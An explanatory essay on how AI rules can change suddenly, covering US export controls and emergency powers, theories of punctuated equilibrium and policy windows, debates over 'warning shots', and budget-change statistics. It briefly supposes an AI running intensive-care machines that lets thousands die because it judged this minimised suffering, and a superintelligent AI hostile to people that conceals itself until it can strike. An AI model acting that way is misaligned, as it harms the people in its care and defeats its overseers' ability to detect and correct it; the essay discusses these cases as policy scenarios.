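# Sudden policy change in AI governance: scenarios, evidence and effects on AI risk

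## What a policy breakthrough is and what scenarios are for

AI governance consists of the laws, government orders, international agreements and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it changes slowly. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, contrasts that pace with a technology that changes in months.

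A policy breakthrough is a change in the rules for AI, or in their enforcement, that is large by past standards and happens in days or months instead of the usual years. A breakthrough in this sense can be a mistake. Breakthroughs matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the most serious worries about AI are that attackers will use these models to build weapons, that their makers will lose control of them, and that whoever owns them will gain too much power.

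A policy breakthrough can restrict AI, deregulate it or nationalise it. One evening in June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the developer Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from the company's two newest models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A year earlier, the same department had announced that it would rescind the previous administration's "AI diffusion" rule on exports (Just Security 2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). The clearest precedent for nationalisation is from outside AI. Between 1916 and the end of 1917, Congress passed 22 statutes that let President Wilson take control of private property for the war, including railroads and telephone systems (Casey, Rennack and Elsea 2024, *The International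 Emergency Economic Powers Act*).

Four measures help to compare such changes. Speed is the time it takes for a rule to bind someone, and it depends on the starting point. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, came two years after scientists found the ozone hole but thirteen years after the first scientific warning. Size is how far the new rule departs from the old one and how much of the industry it covers. Legal force is the consequences a company faces for ignoring the rule. A voluntary framework has little legal force. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) proposed such a framework and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, which would require developers to get official permission to release a model. Durability is how long the rule survives court challenges, elections and changes of mind. A change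 can score high on one measure and very low on another, so calling it "big" or "sudden" is not enough to describe it.

### Who can act fast, and with what

Many of the leading AI developers are American, so American law matters a great deal. Its legal instruments differ mainly in how many people must agree before they take effect.

| Instrument | Who acts | Usual time | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
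| Executive order | The president | Days to weeks | The same or a later president, Congress, a court |
| Export control | The Commerce Department | Days to weeks, sometimes hours | The department, Congress, a court |
| Emergency power | The president, under an existing law | Days to weeks | The president, Congress, a court |
| Statute | A legislature | Months to years | A later legislature, a court |
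| Treaty | Several governments | Usually years | The parties, or one party by withdrawing |

An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. Orders are fast because the president does not have to wait for a vote in Congress or for rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes public comments before the final rule takes effect. They are also easy to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) follows one 1992 order, on what federal contractors must tell workers about joining unions, through reversals in 1993, 2001 and 2009, each by a new president from the other party.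 A valid order can also fail to achieve its aim. President Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week in office, but it was still open fifteen years later.

Export controls are rules on what goods and knowledge a company may send abroad, and to whom, without a government licence. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so a control can apply to a company's own engineers. The quickest way to impose a control is an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. The letter binds at once, without rulemaking, and the government does not publish it. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips to China, according to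 Just Security, but Rozenshtein calls the Anthropic case the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department never published its legal basis, so both analyses had to infer it. About two weeks after imposing the control, the department restored access to one of the models for a list of trusted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

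Emergency powers are powers that Congress has written into law in advance and that the president can use only after declaring an emergency. The declaration itself does little beyond making powers in other statutes available, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. Casey and colleagues count 117 such statutes. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets them block or regulate a wide range of transactions with foreigners.

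Measures adopted this quickly can outlast several presidents or be struck down in court, but in both cases they have real effects while in force. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under the 1977 act, and 39 were still running. Such emergencies often last nearly a decade, and the first, declared in 1979 over the American hostages in Iran, was in its fifth decade. They last partly because Congress can end one only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. President Trump also used the act to impose broad tariffs by executive order, but the Supreme Court struck those down by six votes to three in February 2026. *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (Howe, 2026) reports that importers had by then paid an estimated $200 billion or more, and the court left open whether they would get it back.

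The government can use some emergency-style laws without declaring an emergency. One is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets it direct private companies' production for national defence. In February 2026 the defence secretary threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The state would then have directed a company without owning it, a middle ground between regulation and nationalisation.

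A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must approve the same text and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Opponents can stop a bill at any of these steps, so statutes are slow to pass. They also last, because a repeal has to go through the same steps. A frightened or determined Congress can still act quickly, as it did with Wilson's 22 wartime statutes.

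Treaties are slower still, because governments must first agree on a text and then, in most cases, ratify it at home. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, negotiators took nine years to agree on the Law of the Sea convention and 14 months to agree on the Mine Ban Treaty, which used a procedure designed for speed. The two conventions on nuclear accidents that followed the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 took only five months. The newsletter attributes this largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had experts and treaty lawyers and included the Soviet Union as a member. No similar body exists for frontier AI, so five months looks like a lower limit for an AI treaty.

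### Events, windows and warning shots

Legal power explains how fast a government can act. The terms for describing when it acts come mostly from political science, particularly from John Kingdon, whose 1984 book on how issues reach the government agenda introduced two of them.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Kingdon defined the term loosely, but DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, prefer the political scientist Thomas Birkland's stricter definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must cause harm or reveal possible harm to an identifiable place or group, and officials and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, meets this definition. DeLeo and colleagues conclude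 that Covid-19 was not a focusing event in this sense, because it spread over months and experts had expected something like it. Birkland also spoke of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will hold.

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal that was blocked can pass. In Kingdon's account, it opens when people recognise a problem, a workable solution is at hand and the political mood is favourable at the same time. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes later work that distinguishes an agenda window, in which an issue gets a serious hearing, from a decision window, in which somebody assembles the votes. A proposal can get a hearing and still fail to win enough votes. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close unused because attention moves to another problem.

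Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" for very different things. Here it means an event short of the feared catastrophe that makes the danger credible to people who doubted it. *Warning shot*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires the event itself to be a global catastrophe, one that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people worry about the next. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern argues that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, because otherwise people would call it a disaster. The Option Space includes any event that makes extreme future risks vivid, such as the discovery of the ozone hole and, arguably, the release of ChatGPT. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on superintelligence, uses the term for an actual disaster caused by an AI much weaker than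 the kind the book mainly warns about. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) tries to distinguish related terms ("fire alarm", "trigger event", "Sputnik moment") and acknowledges that people use them inconsistently.

The definition matters because two people who agree that a warning shot is likely within five years may be expecting very different events, such as a chatbot that threatens its users and a pandemic. Gwern makes a more basic objection, that the term is circular. Someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot has only promised to be convinced by whatever turns out to be convincing. The same objection applies to the definition given above, because it includes the event's effect on doubters. Birkland's "potential" is a reasonable fix, because an analyst can describe a possible event in advance and estimate its effect on opinion separately.

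### Scenarios and how people build them

Policy breakthroughs are rare, and for AI there are few past cases to count. Experts disagree about the probabilities and about which model of events is right, a condition planners call deep uncertainty. Scenarios are a tool for planning under that uncertainty. A scenario is a consistent account of how events could unfold from stated assumptions, with or without a probability attached.

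Readers easily mistake scenarios for forecasts. A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date, such as a 10 per cent chance that Congress will require licences for frontier models before 2029. Anyone can check a forecaster's accuracy over many such questions. An exploratory scenario starts from the present and describes what could follow. *AI 2027*, a fictional timeline in which AI systems speed up AI research, is a well-known example. A normative scenario starts from an outcome its writer wants, such as a working treaty, and works backwards to the steps that could bring it about. In a tabletop exercise, participants play ministers, officials or executives in a facilitated session and decide how to respond to an invented crisis, so the course of events depends partly on who takes part.

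The confusion does harm because adding detail to a story tends to make it feel more plausible even though it makes the story less likely. A story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true as written (0.8 to the power of ten).

The scenario method dates from the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, wanted to think about a war between two nuclear powers. No such war had ever happened, so he wrote out step by step how one might start and continue, and borrowed the word "scenario" from film. Pierre Wack brought the approach into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. By 1972 his team was showing managers futures in which the oil-producing countries held back supply and prices jumped. Wack argued that some producers already earned more than they could usefully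 spend, so they had little reason to pump faster. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and imposed an embargo, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Shell had rehearsed this situation, but the common claim that it therefore coped better than its rivals relies heavily on the recollections of its own planners.

This work produced a procedure with six basic steps. Suppose a national AI safety institute is considering whether to hire inspectors for a licensing system that does not yet exist.

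1. Pick the decision. Here it is whether to hire now, later or never.
2. List the driving forces, such as the pace of AI progress, public opinion, elections and relations between the United States and China.
3. Separate the near-certain from the uncertain. The date of the next election may be fixed. Whether an AI system causes a visible disaster before then is anyone's guess.
4. Build contrasting futures from the uncertainties that matter most. Disaster or no disaster, combined with a government that favours or opposes regulation, gives four.
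5. Test each option in every future. Early hiring might waste money in three of them and be indispensable in the fourth.
6. Choose signs to watch, such as a draft licensing bill or a run of serious incidents, that would show which future is approaching.

With more than two or three uncertainties, a simple grid no longer works, so planners use morphological analysis. They list every combination of the uncertain factors and remove the ones that make no sense. The Centre for Future Generations did this for advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team started with 25 factors, cut them to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have adopted a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. The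 nine questions gave 512 possible combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten futures.

Deciding which futures to discard took judgement. The team dropped those in which Washington and Beijing race for AI supremacy before AI can automate AI research, reasoning that governments would not yet treat AI as a security priority. A sceptic could reply that governments also race because of what they expect to happen. The team also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models for free and no large-scale misuse follows. It thought the dangerous versions were more useful to policymakers, though it did not consider the harmless ones unlikely. This is a sensible way to prepare officials, but it means the finished set can't be used to estimate probabilities, so a catastrophe in seven of ten futures would not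 imply a 70 per cent chance of one.

An institute like the one in the example most needs to know what makes a sudden change in the rules for AI likely and how such a change would affect AI risk.

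## Theories of why policy changes suddenly

Sudden policy change became a separate subject of study because the older theory of policymaking, incrementalism, did not explain it. According to incrementalism, busy officials with limited information start from last year's policy and adjust it a little. This describes most budgets in most years, but not the years when a programme doubles or disappears. Four theories from political science are meant to explain both gradual and sudden change. A fifth, from economic history, concerns what remains after a crisis ends. All five come from work on subjects such as nuclear power, oil spills, transport and war, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

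### Punctuated equilibrium

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed this name from biology, where it describes species that stay nearly the same for very long periods and then change quickly. Their starting point is that attention is scarce. Thousands of issues need decisions, but the president and Congress can attend to only a few at a time, so small communities of specialists handle the rest. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, trace the path from calm to upheaval roughly like this:

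1. Specialists in agencies, committees and industry settle the issue among themselves. Where one interest dominates, they form a "policy monopoly".
2. A simple, favourable image keeps outsiders away. Civilian nuclear power once stood for economic progress and technical expertise.
3. Complaints arrive, and the monopoly absorbs them with small adjustments. This is negative feedback, which works like a thermostat.
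4. The image changes. Critics persuaded people to see nuclear power as a danger to themselves and the environment.
5. Politicians, courts and state governments that had left the issue alone now claim a say in it. Their involvement attracts more attention, which brings in more of them. This is positive feedback.
6. The newcomers rewrite the rules and set up new institutions, which stay in place after public attention has moved on.

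American crime policy changed suddenly in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Baumgartner and colleagues can't tell which of the three trends drove the others. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

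A dramatic event can set off a sudden policy change, but so can a long run of minor ones. Similarly, when grains of sand fall one at a time on a pile, they cause mostly small landslides but occasionally an enormous one, even though the grain that triggers it is no bigger than the others.

The best evidence comes from budgets. Baumgartner and colleagues studied yearly percentage changes in 60 categories of American federal spending authority, adjusted for inflation, from 1947 to 2003. A great many changes were close to zero, few were moderate, and far more were extreme than in a bell curve, the shape expected if officials adjusted spending smoothly in response to many separate signals. The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are frequent.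 Researchers have found the same pattern in American states and in Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium, so it does not depend on the American separation of powers.

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the pattern to friction, meaning the effort it takes to notice a problem, agree on what it is and get a decision through the required procedures. Hearings, news coverage and new bills, which need few people's consent, come in milder bursts than laws and budgets, which need many. In a simplified example, pressure for tighter AI rules grows by one unit a month. A government without friction makes twelve small changes a year. A government that acts only when the pressure reaches twelve units makes no changes for eleven months, then one that is twelve times as big.

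If AI policy works this way, opponents who block modest bills year after year may eventually face one severe law. But this assumes that pressure builds up, and public attention often fades instead. Regulation is also much harder to measure than spending, so the statistical evidence about it is weaker.

### Multiple streams

Kingdon called problems, proposals and politics "streams" because they develop separately and for different reasons. All three must coincide to open a policy window. Officials notice problems through statistics, disasters and complaints about existing programmes. Specialists write proposals and criticise each other's for years, and the proposals that survive look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them. Politics changes with elections and the public mood. A policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for someone who puts time, money or reputation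 into a proposal, waits until the three streams come together and then presents the proposal as the answer to the problem.

A solution often exists before the problem it ends up solving. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that attention rarely lasts long enough for anyone to work out options from scratch.

Airline deregulation shows that policy can change suddenly without a disaster. Economists had criticised federal control of fares and routes for years. In the 1970s, deregulation became a possible answer to inflation because competition was expected to lower fares, and Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. Trucking and railways followed in 1980. Kingdon used the term "spillover" for this effect, in which success in one field makes a similar change easier in a neighbouring one. The case also shows that a policy window can open for people who want fewer rules.

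DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the framework applies to ambiguous situations, where there is more than one way to think about the same problem. Suppose criminals use a freely downloadable AI model to shut down hospitals. People could see the problem as careless hospital security, open models, policing or AI progress in general, and each view implies a different law. Whoever defines the problem therefore strongly influences which solution is chosen.

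The theory's main fault is that it is so loose that it is hard to name a law that would contradict it. Once a law has passed, an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political mood that preceded it.

### Focusing events

Birkland asked how sudden, visible events affect the groups that already care about an issue. Defenders of existing policy normally have an advantage, because they know the subject and can settle matters quietly. That advantage shrinks when officials and the public learn of an event at the same time. Groups that want change then use the event as proof that current policy has failed. The defenders try to limit its influence, for instance by calling it a freak accident or evidence that the safety systems worked.

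Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied this struggle in natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Whether groups then mobilised, and to what effect, varied with the kind of event and how groups in the field were organised. Few people campaign about hurricanes before one strikes, so attention afterwards goes to relief and rebuilding. After a big oil spill, environmental organisations are ready with demands. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, supporters and opponents of nuclear power both had organisations, and they fought for years over what the accident meant.

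AI looks most like the nuclear case. Developers and safety advocates both have policy staff in Washington, and each side would publish its own explanation of an event within hours. Even if one side thought the event's meaning was obvious, the other probably wouldn't.

### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier, working with Hank Jenkins-Smith from the late 1980s, developed a theory that focuses on beliefs, whereas Baumgartner and Jones focus on attention. In his theory, an advocacy coalition is a set of politicians, officials, researchers, journalists and campaigners who share beliefs about a policy and coordinate over a decade or more. Sabatier sorted those beliefs by how firmly people hold them. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much to trust markets, and almost never change. Policy core beliefs concern the policy area, such as how serious a danger is and who should decide about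 it, and rarely change. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the threshold at which a rule applies, and people revise them fairly readily.

Minor policy change happens when coalitions learn from evidence and adjust the details. Major change usually requires the dominant coalition to lose power, because its members won't give up their core beliefs. An election, an economic crisis or a disaster can take away its votes, money, public support or legal authority, but the rival coalition still has to use that opportunity to change policy. Coalitions can also reach a bargain if both find a stalemate intolerable.

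This predicts different timing from a theory based on attention. The stock market crashed in October 1929, but the New Deal began in March 1933, after an election had replaced the president and many members of Congress. Someone who looked for a policy response only in the months after the crash would have concluded that the crash had failed to change policy.

Coalitions in AI show some signs of hardening. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes the fight over SB 1047, a failed California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Its sponsors made substantive concessions, but its vocal critics largely kept opposing it. Sabatier would explain this by saying that the concessions changed details while the critics objected to the bill's core. The critics may also simply have expected to win. Most AI coalitions are only a few years old, so they may be less stable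 than the ones Sabatier had in mind.

### The ratchet

In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that a crisis leads the public to demand action, and the government takes on new powers that it only partly gives up when the crisis passes. Its power settles below its peak during the crisis but above the level it would have reached without one. The remaining powers last because agencies and the people who benefit from them defend what they have, courts have accepted the new powers, and citizens have got used to them.

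Higgs cared more about the scope of government authority than its spending. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the war with Germany. President Roosevelt relied on it in 1933, in peacetime, to close every bank in the country. The 1977 emergency powers act that presidents now use often descends from it. Similarly, employers across the United States began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the Second World War, and they still do.

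The claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe how large government would have become without the crisis. Many emergency measures do end. Washington returned the railroads to their owners in 1920, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not outlast his administration. Powers seem to last when they are written into statute, or when an agency or an industry comes to depend on them. A licensing office with a staff and a budget would be more likely to last than a letter to one company.

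### Conditions for a sudden change in AI rules

The theories suggest five conditions under which the rules for AI could change within days or months.

| Condition | Main theory behind it | What it could look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A visible event | Focusing events | Hospitals or power stations fail, and everyone hears of it on the same day |
| Agreement on its cause | Multiple streams | Investigators trace the failure to an AI model within weeks, and most people accept the finding |
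| A drafted proposal | Multiple streams | A text that already defines the models it covers and names the agency in charge |
| An actor with authority | Punctuated equilibrium | A president with a usable existing power, or a party leader with the votes |
| Weakened opponents | Advocacy coalitions | Developers who disagree among themselves, have lost public trust or want the rule |

A statute probably needs most of these. Executive action can happen with fewer because it faces less friction. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 required an official with authority and a legal instrument, but not agreement in Congress or among the public. Sudden executive action is therefore more likely than a sudden law and harder to predict from public signs.

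The conditions also influence each other. A deadly event would weaken opponents and push officials to adopt whatever draft was most readily available. But the conditions don't guarantee that the resulting rule will be good. After a wave of attacks with downloadable models, the available draft might be a ban on such models, which might make attacks harder but do almost nothing about developers losing control of their own systems.

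### The case for being ready

Many people who work on AI risk expect a warning shot to make it possible to pass rules that Congress would reject today. The more careful of them conclude that the proposals should be written now.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the Substack writer gabsherm, supports this with recent American laws. The 2008 bank rescue, which Congress passed about two weeks after receiving it, was based largely on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. The PATRIOT Act, passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, relied on existing surveillance proposals that had lacked political support. A 2022 law that requires infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

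Other writers expect even less time for AI. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the moment when a president takes superintelligence seriously will resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. Chatham House, a London research institute, likewise finds that crises tend to activate mechanisms that already exist. It stresses how people frame the crisis, who has legitimate authority, what coordination channels exist and whether incentives align.

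Some AI safety advocates have turned the idea into a checklist for a "February 2020" moment, named after the last weeks before Covid became the most important issue in the world. Each organisation picks the one to three crises most likely to make AI the top issue in American politics. For each crisis, it lists specific tasks that staff can start at once, and it updates the plan at least twice a year. It then works backwards from the tasks to find what is missing today. For example, if one task is to brief a committee's staff on day one, somebody has to get to know those staff beforehand. People who had made such plans reportedly found them useful in the smaller response to the breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

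Advocates of the checklist argue that officials in past crises had no time to think and fell back on what they already knew. Ben Bernanke, who headed the US central bank in 2008, had spent his academic career studying the Great Depression. A proposal that is ready before a crisis is more likely to be adopted, whether or not it is a good one. After the 2001 attacks, the US government adopted reforms from earlier reports on intelligence, but it also invaded Iraq, which some officials had wanted to do for years.

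The evidence has two gaps. As gabsherm points out, the successful drafts all came through relationships inside government, so they don't show that an outside group with a good document would get a hearing. The examples are also all laws that passed. Drafts that went unused in a crisis are hard to find, so nobody knows how much having a draft ready improves the odds of a law passing. Industry can prepare too, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in Washington.

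### The case against counting on a shock

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht argues that hopes for a shock are too vague, and he doubts that AI progress will reliably produce one. Safeguards on the leading models may stop amateurs, so the first people to get past them could be determined and well funded, and the first serious harm could be enormous. Near misses rarely make national news. Job losses may appear as slightly fewer openings each year, with no single month bad enough to make headlines.

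The sandpile model is a partial answer, since many small harms can add up to a sudden policy change without any single shock. Leicht also concedes that the situation would be different if downloadable models caught up with frontier models, because no company could then enforce safeguards on them. Neither point helps someone whose plan depends on a particular kind of event happening before a particular date.

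A shock can also happen without people connecting it to AI. Leicht expects a cyberattack carried out with AI to look like the work of an unusually good group of hackers. The power cuts and ransom demands would come first, and questions about the attackers' tools would come much later, when the window for policy change may have closed. He therefore wants organisations to invest in tracing harms to AI quickly. This is one of the more useful proposals in the dispute, because it would help whichever harm comes first.

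Campaigners for a pause in AI development go further and argue that people understand a warning only if somebody has prepared them for it. If an AI system running intensive care machines let several thousand patients die because it had concluded that this minimised suffering, reporters would hear of it one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on an explanation. On this view, a warning works when people already know that such an event would confirm the danger, recognise it at once and can see what to do next. The favourite example of success is ChatGPT, which people noticed because many of them had believed that computers could not hold a conversation.

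Covid is a counterexample to the view that the public must be persuaded before a crisis. Few citizens had thought about pandemics before 2020, yet governments changed the rules of daily life within weeks. A large enough harm can produce a large response without much prior persuasion. But it may not produce the response that a particular movement wants, and campaigners have a good point there. Persuading people beforehand is also compatible with drafting laws beforehand, since the two compete only for money and staff.

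A more pessimistic argument is that the response could make things worse. Good AI policy requires many separate decisions to be right, and a fright only makes officials more afraid. Those who misunderstood the problem beforehand will still misunderstand it, and they will now be in a hurry. They might impose strict rules on the most cautious developers, who are easiest to reach, and leave reckless ones elsewhere alone. They might nationalise AI development and continue it. Or they might conclude that AI is so powerful that their country needs much more of it. Higgs's ratchet makes these mistakes more worrying, because a bad emergency rule may last.

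Leicht draws a comparison with France in the 1930s, which took German rearmament seriously and strengthened the Maginot Line, a row of fortifications along the border. In 1940 German tanks went around it through the Ardennes. Leicht expects the first big AI scandal to involve something like a deepfake, and he thinks the positions politicians take then will be hard to change later. Kingdon's concept of spillover, by contrast, suggests that one success can make the next easier.

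The pessimistic argument against panicked change is strong if current policy is roughly adequate. It is weaker if current policy leads to disaster, because even a change that is unlikely to help may then be worth trying. Most pessimists do think current policy leads to disaster, but they reply that a random change to a complicated system is still far more likely to break something than to fix it. The best argument for writing a draft policy in advance is that it would make the change less random, although its writers would not control which draft officials pick.

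*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doubts that a warning would be useful. It argues that a superintelligent AI that had turned against people would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survive will come from a much weaker system. Developers could then cite the disaster as a reason to build smarter AI. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a bioweapon, for example, companies could reply that the model was too stupid to notice.

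If Anyone Builds It also compares AI with spaceflight. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could work out the probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers cannot take apart a model's behaviour like this, so they learn much less from an accident. The book cites Covid as a wasted warning. Whatever its origin, the pandemic gave governments a strong reason to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but as of August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted around the world.

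They also want people in government to prepare, because politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster to justify a ban, as some American officials used the 2001 attacks to justify invading Iraq. This possibility fits the readiness case, but they still want action now in case no warning comes. Almost nobody in this dispute recommends just waiting. The disagreement is over whether to use political credibility now or save some of it for a better moment.

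The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 offers a partial test. Leicht argued in 2024 that safety advocates had used the policy window it opened too early. In his account, they asked for rules against dangers that did not yet exist, so the drawbacks would be felt long before the benefits. Some officials came to overestimate how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and the advocates lost credibility when evidence suggested that the risk was more limited at that time. Their opponents also organised. He thought the advocates should have concentrated on building government institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which had drawn much less resistance.

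The American institute's mission has since been narrowed, so building institutions was a less reliable strategy than he hoped. He had warned that ties to contested policies endangered such institutions. He also granted that anyone who thought 2023 was the only chance should have pushed harder, so whether his approach was right depends on how many policy windows are still to come.

### Testing a candidate warning shot

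Sceptics who want to halt the development of superintelligence have proposed eight criteria for judging in advance whether society would respond to a given event. One of them, whether a respectable policy response is ready, does not depend on the event. The table applies the other seven to the two disasters that people in AI safety mention most.

| Criterion | Pandemic made with AI's help | AI-driven attack on power or water |
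|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Plausible | Plausible |
| Early enough to act on | Doubtful, since coping with it could absorb everyone | Probably |
| Felt strongly | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, if attacks worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if very severe or technically surprising |
| Blamed on AI | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Turns people against AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |

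A pandemic would be hard to blame on AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid and the 1918 flu came from, and a pathogen made with AI's help might show no sign of it. An AI developer's records might reveal that help, but a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or use a downloadable model that keeps no records.

Cyberattacks show that people react to disruption more than to technical sophistication. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol.

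Hardly any candidate does well on the last criterion, because AI is also part of the remedy. After a pandemic, people would want AI to help design vaccines. After a cyberattack, developers would offer AI to find and repair vulnerable software. Armed robots on city streets might frighten voters, but they also spare soldiers' lives in war, so the public may want more of them.

The last criterion also builds in a goal, because under it a response succeeds only if people turn against AI development itself. Someone satisfied with stronger security rules for water companies would judge the cyberattack a much more successful warning. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about an event and still disagree on whether the warning had worked.

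### Why nobody can date a change

All of these theories are better at explaining a change after it happens than at predicting when it will happen. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge this. Their theory predicts the overall pattern of change across a government, and they expect some policy somewhere to be in upheaval almost all the time, but they do not claim to foresee when attention will shift in a given field or what will result. The problem is worse for Kingdon's theory of policy windows, because the surest sign that a window was open is that a policy change was adopted.

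Analysts can check some of the five conditions in advance. They can find out which bills exist in draft, which powers a president could use this week and whether developers are united against a rule or split. They can't know what the event will be, when it will happen or what story people will tell about it. Seismologists can't predict the day of a large earthquake either, but they can estimate how often a fault produces one because they have long records for many faults. Serious attempts to regulate frontier AI go back only a few years, which leaves little data for a similar estimate.

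## What earlier shocks did to laws in other fields

Other fields have the long policy records that AI lacks. Some researchers count every change in a policy over decades, which shows how often it changes abruptly. Others follow a single shock and ask which law resulted and who had drafted it.

### How often policy jumps

Budgets are the easiest policy to measure because each year's decision is a number. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues compared national budgets in seven countries, as well as American state budgets and Danish local budgets. All of them had the same excess of tiny and huge changes as American federal spending.

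The chance of a very large change depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Under the bell-shaped normal curve, the odds of a change more than four standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the average are about 1 in 16,000. The Laplace curve has a sharper peak and fatter tails. If it has the same variance, the chance of a change beyond *k* standard deviations is e^(−k√2). For *k* = 4 that is e^(−5.66), or about 1 in 290.

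| Distance from the average | Normal curve | Laplace curve |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a quarter of a standard deviation | 20% | 30% |
| Between one and two standard deviations | 27% | 18% |
| More than four | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 290 |
| More than five | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1,200 |

One American dataset has 3,106 yearly changes in the budgets of individual programmes. If the changes followed a normal curve, at most one would be expected to lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with about eleven if they followed a Laplace curve. An analyst who assumed the normal curve would treat changes this large as nearly impossible, even though they happen every few years.

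Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, extended the count from budgets to laws, executive orders, hearings, elections and news coverage. None of their 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium followed a normal curve. Their preferred measure was L-kurtosis, which single outliers distort less than ordinary kurtosis. It is about 0.12 for a normal curve and 0.24 for a Laplace curve. American statutes and executive orders both scored 0.25, so the Laplace column is a fair guide to them. Programme budgets scored 0.48, indicating even fatter tails.

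These results only partly support the idea that friction causes the jumps. The averages rise in the expected order, with budgets highest. But executive orders and statutes have the same score, even though an order needs one signature and a statute needs two chambers of Congress. Hearings in the House of Representatives, which a committee chair can schedule, scored higher than either, at 0.33. The series for statutes and orders also record only the share that dealt with each of 19 topics. A minor amendment counts as much as a complete overhaul, so the series track when Washington turned to a subject but not how much it changed the rules.

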